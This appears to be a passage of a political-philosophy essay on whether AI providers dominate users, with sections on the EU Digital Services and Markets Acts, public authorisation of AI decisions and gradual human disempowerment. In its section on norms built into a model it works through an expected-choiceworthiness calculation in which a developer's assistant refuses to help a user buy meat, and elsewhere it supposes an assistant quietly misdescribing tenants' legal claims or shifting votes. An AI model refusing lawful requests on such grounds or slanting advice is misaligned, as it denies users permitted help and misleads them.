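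Even easy switching between providers may not be enough. Nineteenth-century American "labour republicans" complained that a worker could leave any particular boss but could not earn a living without one. Likewise, if every provider reserves the right to change its assistant without notice, tenants who switch will still depend on the will of whichever provider they choose.

Customers also leave only over changes they notice. The tenants would notice at once if the assistant refused to discuss rent strikes, and might cancel their subscription, but they might never notice if it began to describe weak legal claims as hopeless. Competition therefore deters a provider from refusing requests much more effectively than from giving misleading answers, which are the clearer case of domination.

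Some of the people affected are not customers. A job applicant cannot switch away from the software an employer uses to screen her. In the election example, a voter who distrusts the assistant can stop using it, but she is still part of an electorate in which millions of other people use it.

### Domination or inferiority?

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny argues that republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with the kindly master. He thinks people's real complaint is about subordination, or being beneath another person in a social hierarchy. One person can be beneath another by being under the other's power, having less power than the other over third parties, or receiving less respect for no good reason. Such inequalities are less objectionable when they are brief, limited in scope, easy to escape, or part of an otherwise equal relationship.

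On this view nobody can be inferior to a company, because only individual people can rank above or below one another. The tenants' complaint would have to be against the executives who run it. Kolodny's theory therefore explains why people object so strongly when one famous owner orders a change to a news feed that millions of people read. It also explains, more easily than Pettit's theory, why someone who never uses the assistant could still complain. She keeps all her own options, and nobody misrepresents them to her, but she has far less influence over the country's government than an owner who can move 40,000 votes.

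Pettit replies that subordination depends too much on what people feel. In his reading of Kolodny, unequal power subordinates someone only if the stronger person uses or welcomes it, or if the weaker person responds with fear, gratitude or similar attitudes. Weaker people would then have a duty to cultivate defiance, and could blame themselves if they failed. Pettit also mentions Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband has legal power over her. If subordination were the problem, he says, an entirely well-meaning husband would be enough to solve it, and the case for changing the law would be much weaker.

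Pettit probably overstates this. Under the conditions he lists, Nora's gratitude for her husband's restraint would be enough to subordinate her, however kind he was. But his reply is more convincing when applied to AI. The tenants may have no feelings about their provider because they have never considered what it could do to their assistant. They would not count as subordinated, even though their letters still depended on the provider's will. Much of the power that people exercise through software goes unnoticed, so a theory of why such power is wrong should not require anyone to notice it.

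The tenants might have both complaints. The two differ most in how far good intentions can address them. Executives who were embarrassed by their power and refused to use it might reduce the tenants' inferiority, but would still dominate them.

### Limits and a place to complain

A provider could publish a list of things its assistant will never do, but this helps less if the provider can rewrite the list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans such as Frank Lovett deny that self-regulation by the powerful can even reduce domination. That is too strong, because breaking a public promise is embarrassing, and Pettit himself allows that social norms and the fear of disgrace sometimes protect people well enough. But an enforceable limit is more reliable. A law could require providers to announce any change in how their assistants treat legal or political questions,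 and let a regulator reverse any changes they concealed.

The EU took a step in this direction on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, OpenAI reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold. OpenAI must therefore assess and reduce systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, and Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* gives January 2027 as the deadline. Annual audits and researchers' access to data should then make it harder to hide a slant.

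It is less clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe them as applying to its search function. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, also thinks they cover its retrieval of information but not its conversation. However, the Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service and can investigate the systems behind it. If Stan is right, the tenants are better protected when the assistant looks up a law for them than when it advises them without searching.

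People also need somewhere to contest a provider's decisions. Hamilton thinks they are free only if they can hold algorithms and their developers accountable, and he warns that multinational companies can outrun national regulators. The Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms appeal against the removal of a post or the suspension of an account, first to the company and then to an independent body. These provisions do not cover search engines, so ChatGPT's new designation does not give its users these rights. A useful forum would let the tenants' association demand reasons for a change to the assistant and, if the reasons were bad, have the change reversed. Meta's Oversight Board is a partial model, since it can overrule the company's decisions about individual posts. But Meta set up the board and can reject its advice on general policy, which affects far more people.

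### Easier exit and structural separation

Legislators can also make it easier for customers to leave a provider. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a rival and, from January 2027, bans charges for switching. An equivalent law for AI assistants would give users the right to take their files, instructions and conversation history to a competitor in a usable format.

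Interoperability, the ability of rival services to work together, matters when everyone's contacts are on one service. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT from WhatsApp's tools for businesses, while its own assistant stayed in the app. In December Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the policy, and the European Commission opened its own investigation.

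A more drastic option, structural separation, bars a company that controls something essential from competing with the businesses that need it. In 1906 the US Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, since a railway that also owned coal mines could ruin rival mines. A similar rule could stop cloud companies from developing AI models, so that Anthropic would no longer rent its computers from competitors such as Google and xAI. This would lose some benefits of integration, which Marciniak says can reduce costs and give customers a more coherent service. It would also help Anthropic more than it would help the tenants, whose provider could still change their assistant overnight.

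### Competition law

Competition law began partly as an attack on private power. In 1890 Senator John Sherman, after whom the first US federal antitrust act is named, told the Senate that a nation that would not endure a king in politics should not endure one over the production, transport and sale of necessities. This is close to Pettit's argument, because the objection to having a king applies even when he rules well.

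But the Sherman Act does not forbid having a monopoly. American courts let a firm keep a monopoly it won with a better product, and act only if the firm excluded rivals unfairly. Since the late 1970s they have also judged business conduct mainly by its effects on consumers, such as higher prices, so they have little reason to object to a cheap AI assistant that people like.

Two American rulings from 2025 show what this approach can and can't do. In September, a judge who had found that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly barred the company from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its AI assistant, Gemini. He also ordered it to share some search data with competitors, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. In November, another judge rejected the government's claim that Meta had a monopoly in social networking, because TikTok and YouTube now compete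 with it for users' time. That may be a fair description of the market, but Meta can still decide what billions of people see even if it has strong competitors.

The EU's Digital Markets Act comes closer to Sherman's speech. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies so large that other businesses depend on them to reach customers. Gatekeepers must let users take their data elsewhere and must not favour their own products in search rankings. The Commission can enforce these rules without first proving that a practice harmed consumers. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million, which an academic quoted in Maastricht University's *Can Europe resist the digital oligarchy?* called a meaningful step.

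Legislators wrote the act before ChatGPT appeared, but it covers search engines, virtual assistants and cloud services, so the Commission can apply it to some AI products. In July 2026 the Commission issued a binding decision on how Google must share search data with rivals. Search Engine Journal reports that chatbots with a search function can qualify to receive the data. This could help a small company's assistant find information as well as Google's does, although people may reasonably ask who will receive records of their searches.

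Marciniak considers competition enforcement necessary but not sufficient, and would add impact assessments, public research capacity, a say for workers and effective ways to get decisions reviewed. Competition reduces concentration in Lazar's sense, because each company has power over fewer people, and it gives the tenants an alternative. But each of ten rival providers could still change its assistant overnight, and competition would not give any of them the authority to decide, as Apple and Google did, how a whole society should weigh privacy against public health.

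## Must the public authorise decisions about powerful AI?

Apple and Google decided how contact-tracing apps would work in dozens of countries, and no electorate had asked them to. Breaking up either company would not have settled who should have made that decision. A common answer is that the public should, directly or through elected representatives. Four arguments support this answer, though they don't all apply to the same decisions: people are entitled to shape the rules they live under, a model's built-in norms may coerce users who reject them, people need a say to have equal standing, and nobody may impose grave risks on others without their consent.

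### Rules that people live under

*The Right to AI* (2025) appeals to the principle that the public should have input into decisions that affect it. AI influences who gets a loan, who gets into university and which political content people see. Citizens should therefore be able to deliberate about what data these systems use, what they are meant to achieve, and how people can get redress.

The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is too broad. A bakery's closure affects its regular customers, but hardly anyone thinks they should vote on it. Many democratic theorists prefer the narrower principle that people are entitled to a say in rules that somebody enforces against them. If a government makes citizens report their health to an AI app every week and prosecutes those who refuse, citizens should have a say in how the app works. The principle doesn't give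 the same entitlement to someone who chooses to install a similar app, because they can delete it.

Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* distinguishes three ways a community can authorise power. A tax office acts in citizens' name, with their money and legal authority. An ordinary company acts only with their permission, since the law lets it trade but it doesn't represent anyone. Other companies govern on the public's behalf, doing work that a public authority could have done. For example, governments protect platforms from liability for pirated uploads if the platforms remove them promptly, so the big platforms have built filters to find them. Wrongly removing a lawful video costs a platform less than a lawsuit, so the filters remove some lawful videos too. Lazar thinks these platforms are rewriting copyright law without authorisation.

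The platforms might reply that legislators authorised the removal of illegal copies, but nobody voted for the removal of lawful parodies too. Lazar holds companies that govern in this way to much the same standards as a government, and holds companies that only trade to lower standards. So the argument is strong against a copyright filter, or an assistant that every school must use, but it doesn't show that the public must approve every new model.

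### Norms built into a model

The argument from coercion starts with cases like the assistant that won't let its user buy meat. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, by Andre Steingrüber and Kevin Baum, asks whether such cases show that the people affected, and not experts, should choose a model's norms. Reasonable people disagree about ethics, so a developer can't prove that its norms are correct. A fair vote might justify them politically instead. According to Steingrüber and Baum, anyone who argues this way has to show four things:

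1. A developer's norms can coerce users.
2. That coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure could justify it.
4. Leaving the norms to experts could not prevent it.

They think all four claims are open to doubt. A developer can coerce people indirectly, just as an abusive partner can by controlling a bank account. But if an AI assistant won't order meat, a user who can open another app or walk to the butcher's is no more coerced than the customers of a vegan supermarket. He would be coerced if the shops near him took orders only through that assistant.

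If there is coercion, its critics have to say that it is wrong while also saying that nobody can be sure what is right and wrong. They can say both, because people can be surer of some moral claims than of others. But a developer might justify its norms by a rule designed for moral uncertainty, such as "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which weighs each moral view by how likely it is to be true. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that helping someone buy meat is seriously wrong, which it scores at −10, and a 70% chance that eating meat is fine, in which case refusing to help is a minor wrong, scored at −2. Helping then has an expected score of 0.3 × −10 = −3, and refusing has 0.7 × −2 = −1.4. Under this rule, the developer should refuse, even though it thinks that eating meat is probably fine. This result depends on the score of −10, and the user could reasonably ask who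 chose it.

A vote would not obviously answer a meat-eater who complains that he can't buy his dinner, because he still couldn't buy it if 60% of the public voted against him. Voting procedures also rely on norms, such as equality between voters, that some people reject. The norms that everyone can accept may be too limited to govern a model, and if a majority adds more, it imposes them on everyone else. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley worries about people who use "democracy" to mean a search for the majority's true values, which they then impose on minorities.

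Finally, experts might avoid coercion without a vote by ensuring that several assistants with different norms are available. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement, public input on selected questions, and safeguards against market dominance by a single AI or by many with the same norms. That seems right. If users have real alternatives, the coercion argument is mainly a reason to keep them open, and it becomes a reason for public control when one system is the only way to get something done.

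### Equal standing

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, complain that calls for public participation often either justify it by its results or discuss how to organise it without explaining why people should have it. If participation is only a means to fairer or more accurate AI, a company that gets equally good results without consulting anyone doesn't need it. Wielinga and Buijsman argue instead that developers can treat the people affected as equals only by listening to them.

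They borrow a definition of domination from the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who thinks people are dominated if others can set the conditions of their actions "without reciprocation". For example, civil servants in Dutch municipalities have introduced algorithms on their own authority. A benefits claimant has to live with the result but has no comparable influence over the civil servants.

Wielinga and Buijsman also cite experiments on what people regard as fair. In a 2019 study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make it seem fairer, but letting the groups discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of them left it as it was. This could mean that people value being heard, or that the discussion convinced them that the division was already the best available. More seriously, a procedure can seem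 fair without being fair, for example if a company listens attentively at a meeting and then ignores everything people said.

Wielinga and Buijsman would not accept such a meeting, because they require representation to be effective, with decision-makers giving due weight to what people say and usually ignored groups guaranteed representation. But equal standing doesn't obviously require a separate say in every system. The claimant already has a vote in municipal elections, so she might be treated as an equal if the council she helps elect had to approve the software.

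### Grave risks

In the speech quoted earlier, Türk responded to talk of civilisational collapse by asking, "who decides what chances we take?" The Straits Times reports that he also called AI governance almost medieval because it had virtually no participation or accountability.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, would keep the ban until there was both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The scientific condition concerns how large the risk is. Even if scientists agreed that the remaining risk was small, the public condition would still matter because it concerns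 who may accept that risk.

The argument for the public condition has three premises: building superintelligence would expose everyone to a serious risk of death, most people have not agreed to this, and nobody may expose others to such a risk without their agreement.

The size of the risk is uncertain. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. That figure reflects opinion rather than measurement, but the argument could still hold if the risk were much lower. About 1 in 40,000 people in Britain die on the roads each year, so even a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would expose each person to forty times that annual risk.

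The claim about agreement is harder to defend, because drivers also expose strangers to a risk of death without asking. If imposing such a risk always required the consent of everyone exposed, any one person could stop all traffic. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving roughly fits this description, since most people use the roads, elected legislators set the speed limits, and insurers compensate victims. A private race to build superintelligence fits it badly, because a few companies decide how much danger to accept and nobody would be left to compensate if humanity went extinct.

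A ban on advanced AI would also harm some people without their consent. A woman with an incurable disease, for example, might think that advanced AI is her only hope. Denying her a possible cure is arguably different from endangering her, but that distinction won't satisfy her, and a government has to consider both the lost cure and the danger. So the argument can't support a veto for every individual. It supports the weaker demand that a decision to take the risk should come from a fair public procedure and not from the people who expect to profit. The people who lose the vote won't have consented, but they will have had as much say as anyone else.

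### Power that the public can check

An electorate can't authorise something it knows nothing about. Lazar therefore adds a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether those who hold power have the authority to use it and are using it properly.

Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, tells each of them privately, and keeps no record. The next day, a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish but can't prove that anyone appointed her. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give her authority and failed. He compares public authorisation to personal consent, which counts for little if the person giving it doesn't know what she is agreeing to. She must also be able to withdraw it, which requires knowing whether it is still in force. *Aggregated Individual Reporting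 for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) makes a similar point about AI already in use and argues that the public needs a way to raise problems with it collectively.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why the public needs more than a letter to each person affected. From 2016 the government sent people automated demands to repay benefits, often calculated by spreading their annual income evenly over the year. Someone who had worked for only a few months could therefore appear to have been earning while claiming benefits. Claimants could see the sum demanded, but the larger problem was the rule used to calculate it. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

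This duty is owed mainly to the whole political community, unlike the right to explanation described earlier. Those in power must be able to explain their decisions when asked, but they don't have to explain every decision or publish everything. Lazar thinks an army that uses AI should explain its decisions in private to the civilian representatives who oversee it, because its enemies would exploit a public explanation. The same arrangement could protect a search engine's ranking method from people who want to game it.

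Patients may reasonably prefer a treatment that works to one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that trials can show whether a drug works, that patients and doctors mostly want the same thing, and that there are good reasons to trust doctors in a well-run system. These conditions often don't hold outside medicine. The company whose assistant might shift an election may have tested it thoroughly, but if it keeps the results secret, voters must take its word that the election was fair.

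### Himmelreich's case against wider participation

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He has five objections.

Himmelreich thinks AI by itself doesn't need democratic legitimation. According to Wielinga and Buijsman, he accepts that institutions need it if they coerce people or have pervasive effects on their lives, but argues that AI has such effects only as part of an institution that already had the power. They reply that social networks and search engines could not have their present influence without their algorithms. Himmelreich is probably right about a welfare office, but the office still has to answer to the public for how it uses the software.

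One objection to further public participation is that it is redundant, because democracies already have parliaments, regulators and courts. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that a law requiring AI-generated text to carry a watermark doesn't mean anybody has democratically decided that companies may replace their translators with watermarked AI. The example shows that laws leave gaps, but a legislature might leave something to private choice on purpose. Further participation is easier to justify where legislators have never considered the question, or where they ignored the people most affected.

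Public participation takes time and money, which the most disadvantaged people lack, so meetings tend to fill up with people who are already influential. *The urban right to AI* (2026) replies that cities already pay for consultations about physical infrastructure, and could spend more on AI consultations when the risk is higher. Participants can also be paid. Wielinga and Buijsman also recommend involving people more in governing AI systems than in designing them, because design takes more unpaid expertise and may mainly benefit the system's owner.

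**Moral myopia.** Himmelreich argues that popular participation creates its own oversights and moral problems. Residents who judge a hospital's triage software may think about their own waiting times and forget patients from the next county. Guaranteed seats would help neglected groups whose members can attend, but would do little for people not yet born. This objection has not been fully answered, though it also counts against experts and officials, as Robodebt shows.

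A vote may not make a discriminatory AI system any fairer, though people often call for democratic AI after hearing about one. Wielinga and Buijsman think that representing the groups such a system harms would probably help, but they admit that there may be better ways to prevent these harms and say that participation matters for other reasons. A man rejected by biased hiring software mainly needs a remedy for the bias, and inviting him to join a panel is a poor substitute.

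Himmelreich still wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, which would suit the benefits claimant well. His objections are strongest against the idea that the public should take part in every stage of every project, and much weaker against the claim that someone answerable to the public should decide whether to take a grave risk. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks but think critics often dismiss it because of misconceptions.

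### Experts, customers and foreigners

One reply to the argument that experts should make these decisions because they are so difficult is that large groups can outperform experts. In his jury theorem of 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. A majority of 1,001 voters who each have a 55% chance of being right is right more than 99.9% of the time, compared with about 92% for a majority of 11 experts who are each right 70% of the time.

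But voters don't judge independently if they all get their information from the same assistant. Even if they do judge independently, the majority in a large electorate is almost certain to be wrong when each voter has only a 45% chance of being right. The experts could also enlarge their panel. Steingrüber and Baum point out that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, whereas supporters of a vote on AI's norms often start from doubt about whether there is one.

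A better reply is that being good at something doesn't give anyone the right to rule. Lazar says that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. According to Stone's summary of *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, the philosopher Sean Donahue argues that rule by experts denies peoples the chance of collective moral achievement. A nation that abolishes the death penalty through public argument achieves something it would not have achieved by obeying a committee. Losing that chance is a real loss, though prisoners awaiting execution might accept it if a committee would abolish the penalty sooner.

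Experts can still do a great deal under public authority. *The urban right to AI* proposes that residents set a system's objectives and the risks they will accept, while engineers choose the technical settings within those limits. The public could likewise set a maximum acceptable risk of catastrophe and leave scientists to judge whether a model meets that standard. If the scientists can't agree, elected politicians have to decide how to proceed.

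Companies argue instead that hundreds of millions of people have already agreed by choosing their products. Lazar doubts this, partly because, as noted earlier, sharing data exposes other people and consent means little without a reasonable alternative. He adds that if a badly run platform cites a well-run rival as the alternative, its users' consent counts only because the rival paid for good governance, so the badly run platform is free-riding. The companies' argument hardly works for grave risks, because someone who buys a subscription can accept a risk to herself but not on behalf of her neighbours.

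Making AI widely available doesn't solve this problem either, because democratic control requires a fair procedure for deciding together. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues give the example of a toy atomic energy laboratory, containing real uranium, that parents could buy their children in the 1950s. Selling it to the public didn't put nuclear energy under democratic control.

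It is much harder to say who should take part. Himmelreich observes that software crosses borders so easily that the society living under AI is global. One answer is to give a vote to everyone affected. An American decision about superintelligence would then need a world electorate, because Americans are only about 4% of the people it would endanger. Another is to give a vote only to people on whom the rules are enforced, but then Kenyans would have no claim to a say in an American law permitting a machine that might kill them.

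People can be entitled to influence a decision without having an equal vote on it. Foreigners need not vote in American elections to be entitled to information, a hearing, and a treaty negotiated by their own governments. In September 2026, UN rights chief Türk asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on things the technology must never be allowed to do (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Those countries could enforce such limits, but many of the people at risk live elsewhere. A treaty that any country could join would be better, though citizens of dictatorships would still be represented by governments they never chose.

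### Who sets the agenda, and does the result bind?

Many institutions claim to give the public a say. They differ most in who chooses the question the public is asked and whether anyone has to follow the public's answer.

| Institution | Who sets the agenda | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Company consultation | The company | Only if the company chooses to follow it |
| Citizens' assembly | Usually a government or parliament | Rarely, unless a referendum or law follows |
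| Legislation and licensing | Legislators, with regulators adding detail | Yes, within the country |
| Local decision on a data centre | A developer's application or a residents' petition | Often, but only for that area |
| Halt until the public agrees | Whoever drafts the halt | Yes, if it becomes law |

**Company consultations.** In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results but kept the existing principles for its commercial assistant, later adding one on disability rights that came out of the exercise. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries how its models should behave, then changed some of its rules and declined to change others.

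*Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* calls such processes superficial at best. That is slightly unfair, since a few rules did change, but the companies chose the questions and could ignore any answer they disliked. Vanacken and Rovelo Ruiz argue more broadly that organisers often involve people after fixing a system's most important boundaries. Anthropic's participants, for example, could say how a chatbot should treat disabled people, but not whether the company should build a more powerful one.

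Ordinary training resembles a vote even less. Developers pay people to compare a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Steingrüber and Baum explain that this technique puts norms into a model but doesn't settle who should choose them.

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen people to hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) suggests using assemblies for AI and mentions those in Ireland, France, Belgium and Canada. Their recommendations have had very different effects. Ireland's parliament asked an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair to consider abortion. The assembly recommended legalisation, and about 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In British Columbia, an assembly designed a new electoral system, which 58% of voters approved in 2005, short of the 60% the government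 required. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but he immediately rejected three of them, and parliament weakened others.

An assembly would suit the question of grave risk, because its members could spend months on something that most voters have no time to study. But if a government asks an assembly how to develop superintelligence safely, it has already decided that someone should develop it, so the members should be able to change the question. The government should also say beforehand whether it will put their answer to a vote in parliament or a referendum, as otherwise it can act only on the answers it likes.

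**Legislation and licensing.** Türk pointed out that a bottle of milk can't reach a shop without layers of testing and regulation. Voters elect legislators who make the safety rules, and inspectors apply them, so the public doesn't need to vote on each bottle. Licensing would work similarly for the most powerful AI. The legislature would decide how much risk is acceptable, and a company would need a regulator's permission before training or releasing a model that might exceed that level. The United States has licensed private nuclear reactors in this way since the 1950s. A licensing body could also inspect secret documents, which would partly meet Lazar's publicity requirement.

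Regulators can lose touch with the public that authorised them. American agencies usually have to publish proposed rules, accept comments from anyone, and respond to significant objections. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) finds that this process favours frequent participants, who have the resources to write technical comments. An AI company's lawyers will write better comments than a worried teacher. The paper suggests that an AI tool could help laypeople express their concerns more effectively, though it would matter who designed it.

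**Local decisions on data centres.** In April 2026 voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a measure that requires the city to get their permission before creating large tax-incentive districts. The measure was prompted by a large data centre that a developer was building there for OpenAI and Oracle, but it could not stop that project. The same month Maine's legislature passed a bill to pause new large data centres until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project in Jay.

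Refusals by local officials don't always last. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township in Michigan voted against rezoning farmland for another OpenAI and Oracle data centre. The developer sued, and in October the township settled and let the project go ahead.

Residents have a good claim to decide whether a data centre is built in their town, because it affects their land, water and electricity, but these local decisions are a poor way to decide about superintelligence. The main effect of a refusal is that the company builds somewhere else, and a town's approval can't authorise a risk to the rest of the world. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 65% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported it. The opponents' most common reasons were electricity costs and water use, so they shouldn't all be counted as opponents of superintelligence.

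**A halt until the public agrees.** Companies may now go ahead unless a government stops them, but under the ban proposed in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, they would have to wait for the public's agreement. This suits an irreversible risk such as extinction, because people can lift a halt later. But a halt is also imposed on people who disagree with it, so it too needs democratic authority, which could come from a legislature but not from a petition, however many people sign it.

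The signatories don't define "strong public buy-in", and polls give different impressions depending on the question. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence" in daily life made them feel. Half said they were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% were equally both. These answers describe a mood, and we can infer little from them about what people would permit. In spring 2025 Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. They chose the rules by 80% to 9%, but could imagine whichever rules they liked.

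In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This figure combines people who would wait for proof with people who would refuse regardless. The institute campaigns for a ban, and the survey covers only one country. Still, only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Polls like these can't authorise a halt, but they are hard to reconcile with a company's claim that the public has already agreed to the risk.

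A legislature that wanted better evidence could hold a referendum after an assembly had spent several months on the question. It could also set an end date, as Maine's bill did, so that the halt would lapse unless legislators voted to renew it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* has no end date, which leaves open who would declare that the public had agreed.

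## Do citizens need economic leverage to keep political power?

A referendum on AI gives citizens little power if the government can ignore the result. In March 1920 rebel soldiers occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled, but workers shut down the trains and the power supply, many civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. The constitution had not stopped Kapp, but he gave up after four days because he could not run the country without their cooperation.

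Some critics fear that AI would let a future Kapp manage without them. Their argument has four steps:

1. Governments and companies need people's work, taxes, spending and military service.
2. People can withhold these things, so those in power have a reason to treat them tolerably that does not depend on law or conscience.
3. AI could come to supply much of what people now supply.
4. People's refusal would then cost those in power very little. Elections and rights might survive on paper, but with much less reason for anyone to respect them.

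*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. People influence society deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but they also influence it because governments and companies need them. A government that wants a productive economy has to educate its workers, and one that wants a large, motivated army has a reason to offer its soldiers political rights. It must also avoid enraging the families its police come from, and individual officers can refuse orders. Companies depend on people too, since consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy and most consumers earn their money by working.

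Being needed protects people only if they can safely refuse to work. Enslaved people in the American South were very valuable to their owners but had no political power, because owners could punish them for refusing. Pensioners, by contrast, do little paid work, and politicians still compete for their votes. But pensioners live in countries that need younger workers, who expect to retire one day themselves. There has not yet been a democracy in which almost everyone is in the pensioners' position.

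### How the loss could spread

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people who lost influence over the economy could use the state to get it back, because influence in one area helps to gain influence in others. A company that replaces its staff with AI has more money for lobbying and advertising, which it can use to make further replacement legal and popular. Tobacco companies have influenced laws and attitudes in this way for decades. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to care whether its citizens are skilled or healthy.

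Culture could also change. An idea that ruined its followers used to die out with them, because only people could pass it on. If AI systems also create and spread ideas, a harmful one could last longer. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, because each company or ministry may just be choosing the cheaper or faster option.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people grow richer but direct a shrinking share of what the economy does. In the extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. They offer far too little evidence for the extreme outcome. Even the milder one is still a forecast, since by their own figures labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60% for over a century.

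Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in such scenarios are mostly passive as their influence declines. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. But people decide what a technology means for them, and they organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a reaction large enough to redirect the technology, which he calls a "social singularity". He also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union, which protects workers more strongly, may absorb the shock better than the United States, whereas Kulveit and colleagues predict a global and permanent loss of influence.

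This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but his examples also support the argument about leverage. The textile workers lost after the government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The screenwriters won because studios could not yet make programmes without them. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed while people are still needed. Jedlička observes that many of the workers now affected are highly skilled and well placed to organise. He disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mostly about what happens later, when governments may be able to predict unrest and send machines to stop it. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a revolt interrupted it.

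### Governments that live on oil

The closest evidence comes from oil-rich countries. Oil earns their governments a lot of money with few workers, so they can keep taxes low and depend less on their citizens' productivity. If citizens need economic leverage to keep political power, these governments should be less democratic.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each state from 0 to 10 for democracy and measured its fuel exports as a share of national income. He controlled for other influences, including average income, the size of the Muslim population and how democratic the state had been five years earlier. He estimated that relying on oil as heavily as Kuwait, Nigeria or Angola lowered a state's democracy score by 1.5 points. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops, which employ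 many more people, did not.

When Ross accounted for the revenue each government raised from personal and business taxes, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17%. So low taxes may explain part of the effect, but most of it must come from something else. He suggests that oil money also pays for patronage and security forces.

The effect was much smaller in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people, an oil field exporting $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points if the average income were $800, but by only 0.16 if it were $8,000. Ross notes that large discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

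A country's history might explain both its oil dependence and its dictatorship. For example, if a corrupt king ruins every other industry, oil will dominate exports by default. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country with itself over time, a method called fixed effects. Ross reports in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he did this.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made the same criticism of the whole literature. They collected data going back to 1800, compared each country with itself over time, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to favour dictatorship. Of 53 states that relied on natural resources, they thought at most eight might have suffered politically.

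Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using the same data. They point out that foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments seized the industry or renegotiated its contracts. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and the difference remained when they used fixed effects. They also argue that Haber and Menaldo were wrong to treat the democratic gains of many oil states as evidence that oil did no harm, because countries without oil had progressed much further. But O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, find no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy.

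The evidence best supports the claim that government-controlled oil money helps existing dictatorships survive. It gives little reason to expect such money to destroy an established democracy, which is what many people fear AI will do.

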